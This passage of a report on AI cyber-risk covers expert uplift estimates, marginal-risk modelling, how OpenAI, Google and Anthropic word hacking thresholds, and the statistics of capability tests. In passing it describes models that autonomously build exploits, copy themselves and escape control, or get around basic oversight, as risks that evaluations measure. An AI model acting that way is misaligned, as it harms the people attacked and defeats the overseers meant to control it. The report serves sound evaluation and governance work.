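| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The experts' estimates agreed for weak AI but differed by a factor of two for strong AI. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical ability and would gain a great deal from a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Group B replied, in effect, that real malicious software is messier than puzzles because it involves many connected problems at once. Both positions are reasonable, and testing AI on more puzzles wouldn't settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend experiments that directly measure how much better people do with AI than without it.

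The estimates come from very few people. For the hardest puzzle, only five experts' estimates remained after some experts left early and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The discussions may also have widened the gap. On the fourth puzzle, one member of group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55% after talking to two colleagues with higher estimates, and might have lowered it in group B.

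Even a factor of two can matter, because errors multiply along with the probabilities. If two experts differed by a factor of two at each of five steps, always in the same direction, their estimates for the whole attack would differ by a factor of 32.

### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

SaferAI later worked with a larger team to model whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, the team divides an attack into as many as 14 kinds of step and estimates the probability that each step succeeds if the previous one did. These probabilities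 also depend on the AI's test scores, which captures some of the dependence between steps that arises when the same AI helps with several of them.

Filling in the numbers was slow. The model of ransomware attacks on small firms alone required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight risk models, the team simulated experts by instructing copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of cybersecurity specialist. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

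The small-firm model is the only one with estimates from both panels. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower than the human experts'. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. They also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 1, while an estimate of how many new criminals AI will attract has no upper limit.

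In seven of the nine risk models, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected harm, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The main reason varied across the models. In some, AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it mainly increased their success or the damage they did. A second set of estimates assumed an AI that could solve every task in the two tests used for the estimates, and total harm was significantly higher than in the first set. Given what OpenAI has since reported about Astra, the second set probably fits current AI better.

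Expected harm fell in two exceptions, the models of state espionage and of ransomware against large firms, and these are a reason for caution. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the no-AI estimates had, leaving out some of the rare, very costly outcomes, and this alone lowers the average. At least part of the apparent fall seems to be an artifact of the method.

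*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests whether simulated panels can substitute for human ones. It cites earlier work in which AI ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's ratings. SaferAI's team advises against basing decisions on its own exact figures.

### Capability and actual harm

A sceptic can accept every test result described so far and still doubt that the results are much use for predicting harm, because defenders adapt, attackers often have other ways to get what they want, and very few people try to cause mass harm. On this view, a model's score could rise from 10% to 90% with no visible effect on the world.

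The usual reply is that a proper estimate of marginal risk already accounts for these objections. Each one concerns a number in the formula, so an analyst can enter that number and see how much it affects the estimate.

Substitutes are the easiest to include. Suppose the hospital attackers can get past the third step with either an unknown flaw or a stolen password, and that the password works 20% of the time. If the two routes fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.95 × 0.80), or 24%. An AI that raises the chance of exploiting a flaw from 5% to 50% now raises the chance of getting past the step from 24% to 60%. That is a 2.5-fold increase, compared with tenfold in the earlier calculation. Anterola and colleagues use the same arithmetic for the first break-in. The sceptic is right that the bare test score exaggerated the effect, but much of the effect remains.

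Defenders' reactions can matter even more, as the email filter showed. The reply is weaker here because the fullest calculation so far leaves those reactions out. Murray and colleagues say that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and that later versions of the calculation could add the defenders' response. The assumption about attackers may be fair for the first months after a model's release, but it's much less safe over several years, since software makers can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws.

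The strength of the third objection depends heavily on the kind of harm. Many people attempt cybercrime. The FBI received 859,532 complaints about internet crime in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic described a criminal with limited technical skill who had used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in about a month. Attempts to kill very large numbers of people are rare, and how often they happen is almost unknown. If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people and AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 10%, expected deaths rise from 100 to 1,000 a year with one attempt every ten years, but from 1 to 10 a year with one attempt every thousand years. Testing an AI model cannot show which rate of attempts is closer to the truth, and a more capable model might itself encourage people to try.

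Anterola and colleagues reached this limit when they applied their method to biology. They found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold, and they treat the exercise as a way to identify what is missing.

Marginal risk also depends on what the analyst compares the new model with. Jackson and colleagues object that many companies use existing AI systems as the baseline rather than a world without AI. If each new model adds 20% to the harm possible with the last one, every release can look acceptable, yet after ten releases the possible harm is more than six times as high. Comparing with a world without AI avoids this problem, but their workshop report points out that such a world is becoming harder to observe. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, fewer attacks without AI will be available for comparison.

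Even the current cost of cybercrime is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The team made its own illustrative guesses about how AI changes the number of attacks and how much more harm follows when anyone can download a model.

Comparing two abilities within one scenario removes some of this uncertainty. If AI makes the third step ten times as likely to succeed, expected harm rises tenfold whether the criminals make 100 attempts a year or 10,000, provided that the AI doesn't also change the number of attempts or the damage. A company can therefore have a fairly good idea of which ability to test first even if it has little idea of the total harm. SaferAI's team likewise suggests using its results to rank risks.

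An analyst needs the total to compare hacking with biology, or either one with a legal limit. California's law on advanced AI, for example, defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether it could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage. An analyst can get an estimate above or below that limit by changing the assumed number of attackers, and Koessler and colleagues warn that fixed limits on risk may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

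## Writing a threshold that a test can settle

Because total harm is so hard to estimate, companies mostly act on capability thresholds. What happens to a model can then depend on how a threshold is worded. A threshold is useful only if people looking at the same test results can agree on whether the model has crossed it.

"Novel exploit discovery" is too vague a threshold for the forty-hospital attack, because two testers can understand a result correctly and still disagree about whether it meets the threshold. Suppose a model finds an unknown flaw in a small, neglected program and builds a working exploit for it. One tester concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, since the flaw was new and the exploit works. Another disagrees, because a good student could have done the same. They disagree because nobody specified six things before the test.

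| What to fix | What "novel exploit discovery" leaves open | A possible answer for the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the target | A hobby project or a well-defended product | Fully updated remote-access software with its standard protections on |
| Breadth | One product or most products | At least 6 of the 10 such products that hospitals use most |
| Autonomy | An expert steering the model or nobody | No human help once the model has the software |
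| Reliability | One success in a thousand attempts or nine in ten | At least one success in ten attempts on each of the six |
| Cost | $50 or $5 million | Under $20,000 of computing per working exploit |
| Comparison | Better than a novice, an expert, the best human or existing tools | Finds flaws that existing scanning tools miss and that the group could not find without AI |

The figures in the right-hand column are made up, and a security expert might dispute any of them. But experts can have that argument before the test, so that afterwards they only need to count the results to see whether the system met the threshold.

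A threshold should specify reliability and cost together because an attacker can pay for more attempts. If a model succeeds one time in ten and each attempt costs $500, then 20 independent attempts cost $10,000 and give an 88% chance of at least one working exploit. The group attacking hospitals could afford that, and it could test each exploit on its own copy of the software without anyone noticing. The same success rate would be much less useful inside a hospital's network, where one failed attempt may alert the security staff.

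The right comparison depends on the actor. A threshold set at the level of the world's best flaw-finders would be reached too late for the criminal group, because a model with an ordinary professional's skill would already give the group what it lacks.

### Three requirements

Gekker and colleagues say a threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure and correspond closely to the threat, and that experts who examine the results should find it easy to agree on whether the model has passed. The threshold can be a test score, a number of flaws found from a fixed list, or a description such as "high-school level", as long as an expert can tell what that level means.

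They suggest a threshold based on detection for their insider, the software developer who attacks an employer's infrastructure. A model reaches it if it can write malicious code and spread from inside the network with a high probability of evading standard security products. This corresponds closely to the threat, because operators monitor these networks and basic products would stop cruder code before it did any harm. It is also fairly easy to measure, since a tester can build a copy of such a network and count the detections. The threshold's weakness is that experts may disagree about whether a model has reached it. If the products miss the intrusion in 35 runs out of 50, one expert may call 70% a high probability and another may not. The tester still has to choose a percentage and name the products.

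Meeting all three requirements at once can be hard. A model's score on a list of known flaws is easy to measure and agree on, but the model might do well by remembering published solutions, while the hospital attackers need flaws that nobody has published. A realistic exercise against a defended network is closer to what the attackers would do, but it costs more and its results are easier to dispute.

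Anthropic has had trouble with both correspondence and agreement. Its early threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without people, did not correspond closely enough to a serious threat. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, because it no longer believed that the ability, at the level it had chosen, called for stricter safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

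Gekker and colleagues treat agreement as crucial because disputes while experts are designing a test do much less damage than disputes over a finished result. Once the result is in, a release may depend on how it is interpreted, which gives some of the people involved a reason to prefer one interpretation.

### The wording for cyberattacks

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for hacking. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks at scale. It could do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

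OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can, "without human intervention", develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

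Google has one level for hacking, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google says "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, at least in its July 2026 version, names no level of hacking ability that would call for stronger protections. Its four thresholds cover known kinds of biological and chemical weapons, new kinds of such weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. A commentary on the company's next risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), pointed out that hacking ability was nonetheless the largest driver of change in the document. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models into tiers. It published the framework to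 comply with California's law on advanced AI.

Comparing the OpenAI and Google wording with the six things a threshold should fix shows how much each company has left open.

| | OpenAI High | OpenAI Critical: exploits | OpenAI Critical: whole attacks | Google Cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Reasonably hardened targets, or flaws that matter in operations | Hardened, real-world, critical systems | Hardened targets | High-impact attacks |
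| Breadth | Not stated | Many systems, all severity levels | Not stated | Not stated |
| Autonomy | Automated | No human intervention | Only a high-level goal | Not required |
| Reliability | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cost | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Comparison | Existing bottlenecks | None | Strategies must be novel | A world without generative AI |

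None of the four specifies a level of reliability or cost. Read literally, OpenAI's exploit condition could be met by a model that produced each exploit once in 10,000 attempts, at a cost of millions of dollars. Google refers to expected harm, which depends on the chance of success, but gives no figure for that chance. Both omissions are avoidable, since companies already include cost in other thresholds. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for models to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Google has a similar level for AI that automates the work of any of its research teams improving AI, at roughly the same cost as the team.

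A tester can tell from results whether a system meets some of the terms in these thresholds, but for other terms someone has to decide what counts as meeting them.

| Word or phrase | What a tester can check | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "functional" | Whether the exploit runs | Almost nothing |
| "zero-day" | Whether the software's maker knew of the flaw | Almost nothing |
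| "without human intervention" | Every instruction that a person gave | Whether preparing the model's tools counts |
| "hardened" | Which updates and protections were in place | Which protections are enough |
| "many" | How many systems the model broke into | How many are enough |
| "novel" | Whether anyone has published the method | How different it must be from known methods |
| "sufficient uplift" | How much better people do with the model | How much better is enough |
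| "severe scale" | Very little before an attack happens | How many deaths or how much damage |

"All severity levels" could mean that the model must produce exploits of every level, from minor to severe, or that exploits of any level count. On the first reading, a model that produced only the most severe exploits would fall short, which OpenAI can hardly have intended. OpenAI's summary is also looser than the threshold. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, it described a model working "without a person guiding each step", which would still allow a person to intervene several times.

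"Severe scale" allows the widest range of answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that developers share no standard figure, but it puts large-scale economic damage at tens of billions of dollars. Under Britain's National Risk Register, an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. California's threshold is $1 billion in damage. A wave of hospital attacks that cost $3 billion would meet California's threshold but fall short of the other two damage figures, though it would still count as catastrophic in Britain if more than 1,000 patients died.

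There are reasons to leave some of this open. In 2024, Anthropic stopped committing to specific tests in advance because such tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold required, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. A fixed figure for "many" could also become outdated. But a company could keep the general wording and publish, before each round of testing, what it will count as "many" and "hardened" in that round. It could change these definitions between rounds, but not after seeing the results they apply to.

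### What the model does alone, or what it adds for a person

OpenAI's Critical threshold is about what a model can do by itself, while Google's threshold is about how much a model adds to what its users can do. The choice between these measures affects how much the tests cost and what they can miss.

Testing a model by itself requires no volunteers, so a tester can run the same task hundreds of times and repeat the test when the next model arrives. But a model can help people greatly before it can do the entire job. Suppose a specialist needs 60 working days to build an exploit, and an AI assistant cuts this to three days but needs the specialist to correct it every few hours. The specialist can now build 20 times as many exploits in the same time, yet the model hasn't met a threshold that requires it to work without human intervention.

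The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this objection to OpenAI's High level, which requires automation. It also called the High wording vague and the Critical level extremely high. Its author was not very worried about the consequences for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company would probably notice small-scale misuse first and could withdraw the model. That reasoning doesn't apply to models that anyone can download.

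A threshold based on uplift would catch the specialist with the assistant, but measuring uplift takes people and time, because researchers have to compare a group that uses the model with a similar group that doesn't. The result can also change with the participants' skill. Google's comparison with a world without generative AI makes this harder, because the second group would have to give up tools that many programmers use every day. Even a well-run trial measures something like time saved or tasks completed, which somebody then has to convert into expected harm.

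Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons is a compromise, since it is based on whether a model could replace a particular sort of person. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, the "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds, and "otherwise" means using only the best AI models of 2023. A similar threshold for hacking could be based on whether a model replaces the exploit developer the hospital group cannot recruit.

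For that group, a threshold on the model's own performance would probably work well enough, because finding and exploiting a flaw is a self-contained job. Such a threshold is riskier for attacks that need expert judgement throughout, because the model might give experts most of its dangerous help while still falling well short of working alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already describes the risk more broadly than the Critical threshold does, to include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". But that phrase defines a category of risk, so a company would still have to say how much lower the barriers must be.

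### Crossing a threshold and releasing the model

A company can release a model that has crossed a capability threshold if its safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum therefore distinguishes enabling capability thresholds, which concern what a model could do without additional safeguards, from acceptable development or deployment thresholds, which concern whether the company may continue training the model, or release it, with the safeguards in place.

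OpenAI's rules forbid releasing a model rated High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and require such safeguards during development as well for a model rated Critical. After judging that Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI concluded that its protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it could release the model. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened those protections.

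"Sufficiently" is harder to test than most of the Critical wording because it requires a single judgement about the model's refusals, the monitoring, the limits on access and the model's own behaviour. Amazon's narrower criterion covers, for example, whether safeguards prevent malicious people from reliably eliciting the capability, and testers can at least try to elicit it themselves. Meta considers how a model is released, so the same model could be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download.

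Other companies' releases can affect a deployment decision even if the capability threshold stays fixed. Google measures "additional" harm against a world without generative AI, but it also considers what other public models can do when deciding on a release. If a rival model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI can relax its safeguards in a similar situation, but it must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Without provisions like these, a careful company could put itself at a disadvantage while the danger came from another company's model. But these provisions also mean that the least careful company can gradually lower the standard for everyone.

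Both decisions usually concern severe harm, so a model could do considerable damage without triggering either. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks by the same low- to medium-resourced actors as the corresponding critical level, but at a smaller scale of harm. The other covers a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches that level when Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control, so it can reach the level because evidence of its safety is weak.

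Google responds less strictly to a tracked level than to a critical one. It assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, but it requires a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) only for a critical level. Tracked levels also differ from alert thresholds, which give early notice that a model is approaching a critical level.

Google has not set a tracked level for hacking, though it may add more tracked levels. A model that helped criminals extort five hospitals, causing serious but not severe harm, might therefore not reach any cyber level in the framework. Google's other policies would still apply, but the cyber risk would count as acceptable under the framework.

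### Companies that write and revise their own thresholds

The companies that set these thresholds also run most of the tests, profit from releasing the models, and can change the thresholds' wording. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic's policy ultimately depends on trust because the company can rewrite it at any time.

Anthropic's February 2026 threshold for automated AI research referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed of overall progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double progress. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant overall progress. Its policy now includes an example in which a normal year brings a ninefold improvement from more computing and better methods combined. Doubling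 the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement.

In July Anthropic changed the threshold again, to exclude cases where progress stays steady only because AI tools make up for a slowdown elsewhere. These cases don't count however much the tools contribute. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may continue as it is. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

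The April change looks like an honest correction, since readers had found an ambiguity and Anthropic said which meaning it had intended. The July change is harder to judge from outside. The reasoning is coherent, but the revision makes the threshold harder to cross, and it came five months after the company said it was becoming difficult to rule out that an earlier version had been crossed. Both facts are public only because Anthropic publishes its changes and the reasons for them.

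A company can also keep a threshold the same and change what happens when a model crosses it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company said it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but crossing a threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did.

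Laws now limit companies' ability to make such changes without telling the public. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain why it made the change within 30 days. The law lets the developer choose its own thresholds.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating the thresholds themselves. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Signatories normally define "systemic risk tiers" for each serious risk, including cyberattacks. They must base the tiers on capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. When they change their frameworks, they must record how and why.

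METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an example framework written to fit the Code. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) lists capability tiers for each risk, protections for each tier, and an estimate of when the company may reach the higher tiers. A company that had to define tiers like these for hacking could hardly leave "many" without a number, although it would still choose the number. A company must also have a tier that its models haven't reached, so it has to write a new one when a model passes its highest tier.

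## Tests that measure the distance to a threshold, and how they mislead

After a company decides how many systems count as "many", it must measure how close its model is to being able to break into that many. It uses capability evaluations, which range from multiple-choice tests that a computer marks in minutes to months-long trials with volunteers. Quick tests are often enough to show that a weak model is far below a threshold, but they are much less useful for a model that is near one.

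### Three designs

Testers can compare a new model with an earlier one, test the bottleneck skill directly, or simulate a large part of the threat. The Frontier Model Forum describes all three as common in the industry.

| Design | What goes in | What testers score | What a good result can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an earlier model | The same standard tasks for both models | The difference between the two scores | The new model is no more capable than one already judged acceptable |
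| Test of the bottleneck skill | Tasks that need the skill the actor lacks | The model's score against that of human experts | The bottleneck is still there |
| Simulation of the threat | A long stretch of the attack in a safe setting | How often the model, or a person using it, gets through | The model does not make this version of the attack feasible |

Comparing a new model with an existing one is the test design that takes the least work, because it reuses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. If the new model scores consistently lower than one that the company considers safe without extra safeguards, the company can accept the new model too. It can also accept a new model that scores about the same as a safeguarded one, if it applies similar safeguards.

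METR used this kind of reasoning for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that small improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and escape control. It then estimated the new model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The estimate was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, and METR called the model a low-risk incremental improvement. A range that wide matters little when the threshold is far away, but it could include the threshold when a model is close to it.

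Benchmarks can also miss a new kind of ability. The Forum gives the example of a model that scores below the best models on general tests but can help with laboratory bench work in a new way. That model might need a thorough assessment despite its lower scores.

To test the bottleneck skill for the group attacking hospitals, evaluators would give the model a fully updated copy of some remote-access software and ask for a working exploit. If the model can't produce one, the group still lacks what it needs, provided that the experts chose the right bottleneck and the group can't fill the gap with something else. For example, one model might be good at ideas and bad at details while another has the opposite strengths, and testing each separately would miss what they can do together.

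With a simulation, testers don't have to guess which step is the bottleneck. They could build a copy of a hospital network, give the model the goal of shutting it down, and see how far it gets. The Forum considers this design the most realistic but extremely expensive, and suggests it may make more sense as an occasional check than as a test of every model. A simulation can also be too easy. Researchers who give volunteers a laboratory, materials and a clear goal have already removed several obstacles a real attacker would face.

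A company can start with a comparison, test the bottleneck skill if the comparison is inconclusive, and simulate the threat only if no bottleneck remains. But the Forum says companies often run these tests in parallel.

### Experts and volunteers

Any of these designs may need people as well as automatic scoring. In expert-led probing, or red teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get a dangerous result out of a model. They can change their approach as they learn what the model is good at, so they may find an ability that a fixed set of questions would miss. A working exploit is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failure to produce one is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because another team with another week might have succeeded.

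What a test measures depends on how much human experts help the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra attacked real software. OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or directions. This rule fitted the Critical threshold, which requires a model to work without human intervention. If the experts had steered Astra away from dead ends, the tests would have measured what an expert and a model can do together, which is closer to Google's threshold for uplift.

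Researchers can measure uplift directly with a controlled trial, in which they randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, but it is hard to recruit enough people. Suppose 8 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 4 of 20 without it. The success rate has doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points worse with the model to 48 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 20% to 40%, the researchers would need about 80 people in each group.

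### Units for the gap

Testers can state the distance to a threshold in at least five units. The examples below come from OpenAI's system card, which includes tests by the security company Irregular, and from two reports by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The reports are AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

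| Unit | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts | How close the other seven came |
| Steps completed | In the same test, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps | Whether the remaining steps are the hardest |
| Human time | Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes | Tasks that are quick for people but hard for AI, or the reverse |
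| Cost per success | Astra's successes cost about a third as much as those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks that neither model can do at any price |
| Difference from a human group | Astra scored 56% on virology questions on which experts averaged 22% | How much the model would help a person |

The first two rows describe the same model in the same test, but one makes the model look much closer to finishing the attack than the other. Results in two units can differ like this because small chances of failure compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model stops at its first mistake. If the model gets each step right 96% of the time, it completes 17.5 steps on average and finishes the attack 27% of the time. If a later model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 27 steps on average and finishes 72% of the time. The later model completes about 55% more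 steps on average but finishes the attack nearly three times as often.

When a model is still far from the threshold, the average number of steps it completes is a better measure of progress than its success rate. In the same imaginary attack, a model that improves from an average of two steps to six still finishes less than 1% of the time, so the success rate alone would show almost no progress.

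Accounting for cost can reverse a ranking based on success rate. If one model costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, each success costs $200 on average. A second model that costs $200 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $400 per success. The second is five times as reliable, but an attacker who can keep retrying would get twice as many exploits from the first for the same money.

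A test score also depends on how many tries the system gets. In one set of Irregular's tests, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, and the lower one when there may be only one chance. *CT0* (2026), a paper on an AI system for cybersecurity, argues that a best-of-several score and a single-attempt score shouldn't be plotted on the same axis, because part of the difference comes from the extra tries.

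The unit to score should therefore depend on the threat. Gekker and colleagues recommend scoring the parts of a task separately when the main worry is a model that helps a person, since that person may need help with only one part. Scoring only complete success makes more sense when the worry is a model acting alone.

### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

A test can rule out a capability if its task is easier than the real one and requires a skill that the real one also requires. If a model can't exploit a known flaw in old, unprotected software, even with a description of the flaw, it won't find and exploit an unknown flaw in updated software. Passing the easier test shows much less, because the model was told about the flaw and didn't have to find it.

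A test can show that a model has a capability only if the task is at least as hard as the threshold. Most tests use a proxy, a task that resembles the real one but is easier in some ways and perhaps harder in others. A high score on a proxy can leave a company unable to argue that its model is safe, without proving that the model is dangerous. OpenAI was in roughly this position in August 2026, when it could not yet rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It reached a stronger conclusion in September, based partly on tests in which Astra broke into a real browser and a real operating system through previously unknown flaws.

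Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. OpenAI's successes still count, because a working exploit proves that the model can build at least that one. But the failures are relevant to whether Astra can build working exploits for "many" systems, which the threshold also requires.

Even when a capability requires being able to do a task, failing that task rules the capability out only if the model failed for the relevant reason. Mythos Preview could not at first complete an AISI simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck on the network's ordinary computers, so the result was not good evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A later version completed the simulation in three of ten attempts.

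### How much ten failures show

Suppose a model attempts an exploit ten times and fails every time. Its true success rate could still be quite high. If the attempts are independent and the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the failures leave plausible, at one-sided 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

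If a model fails to produce an exploit in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, the 95% upper confidence bound. At that rate, it would need only about four attempts, on average, to produce one.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 30 attempts, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

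The invented threshold for the hospital group required at least one success in ten attempts on each of six products, out of the ten that hospitals use most. To rule it out, testers would have to show that the model falls short on any five of the ten. That takes 29 straight failures on each of the five products, or 145 attempts, which cost $72,500 at $500 each. If one attempt succeeds, the testers need more attempts or have to accept that they can't rule the threshold out.

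Having few tasks also limits what we can conclude from successes. AISI's collection of short hacking tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If we treat those six as a random sample of long tasks, the result is compatible with a model that can solve only 61% of long tasks. Running the same six again wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, which is about tasks outside the collection.

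Differences between models are even harder to establish. On AISI's simulated company network, the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and the later version in six of ten. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell among the twenty attempts by chance, the later version would get six or more about 18% of the time. The twenty attempts alone were therefore not enough to show that the later version was stronger, though AISI had other evidence that it was.

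### Why a gap can look too large

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget and further training. If they put in too little, the model looks further from the threshold than it is. Statistics can account for chance variation in test results, but not for this error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside groups using scaffolding have reportedly got more hacking ability from some models than tests before release had measured. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work.

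A small computing budget has a similar effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI by giving six models much larger budgets than usual. They measured the budgets in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
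| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

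The FrontierMath gain comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models, so the exact figure isn't very reliable. The contrast with medicine is harder to dismiss, since a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference there. Hacking looks more like mathematics, because all ten models that AISI tested on a separate set of 71 hacking puzzles were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

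McFadyen and colleagues also separated newer models' improvements into reach (which tasks a model can solve at all), reliability (how often it solves them) and efficiency (how many tokens it uses). Newer models gained reach on every benchmark in this part of the study and reliability on most, while efficiency gains were uneven. Because the newest models often do best with a large token budget, a test that keeps the budget small can increasingly understate what they can do.

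Giving more tokens to a model that runs out doesn't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the token limit on about 81% of the hacking puzzles it failed, but substantially larger budgets barely raised its success rate. It was probably using the tokens without getting closer to a solution. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on the hacking puzzles in Cybench rose with the budget, but more expensive runs did not reliably score higher on a test of defensive investigation.

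McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets instead of at a single budget. An analyst could then read off the result at $20,000 for the hospital group and at a much larger budget for an intelligence agency. Their own method generously counts a task as solved if any of a model's answers is right, and in some runs the model is told whether each answer was correct before it tries again. That is reasonable for exploits, because an attacker can see whether one works, but it would make a model look too capable at tasks where the user can't recognise the right answer.

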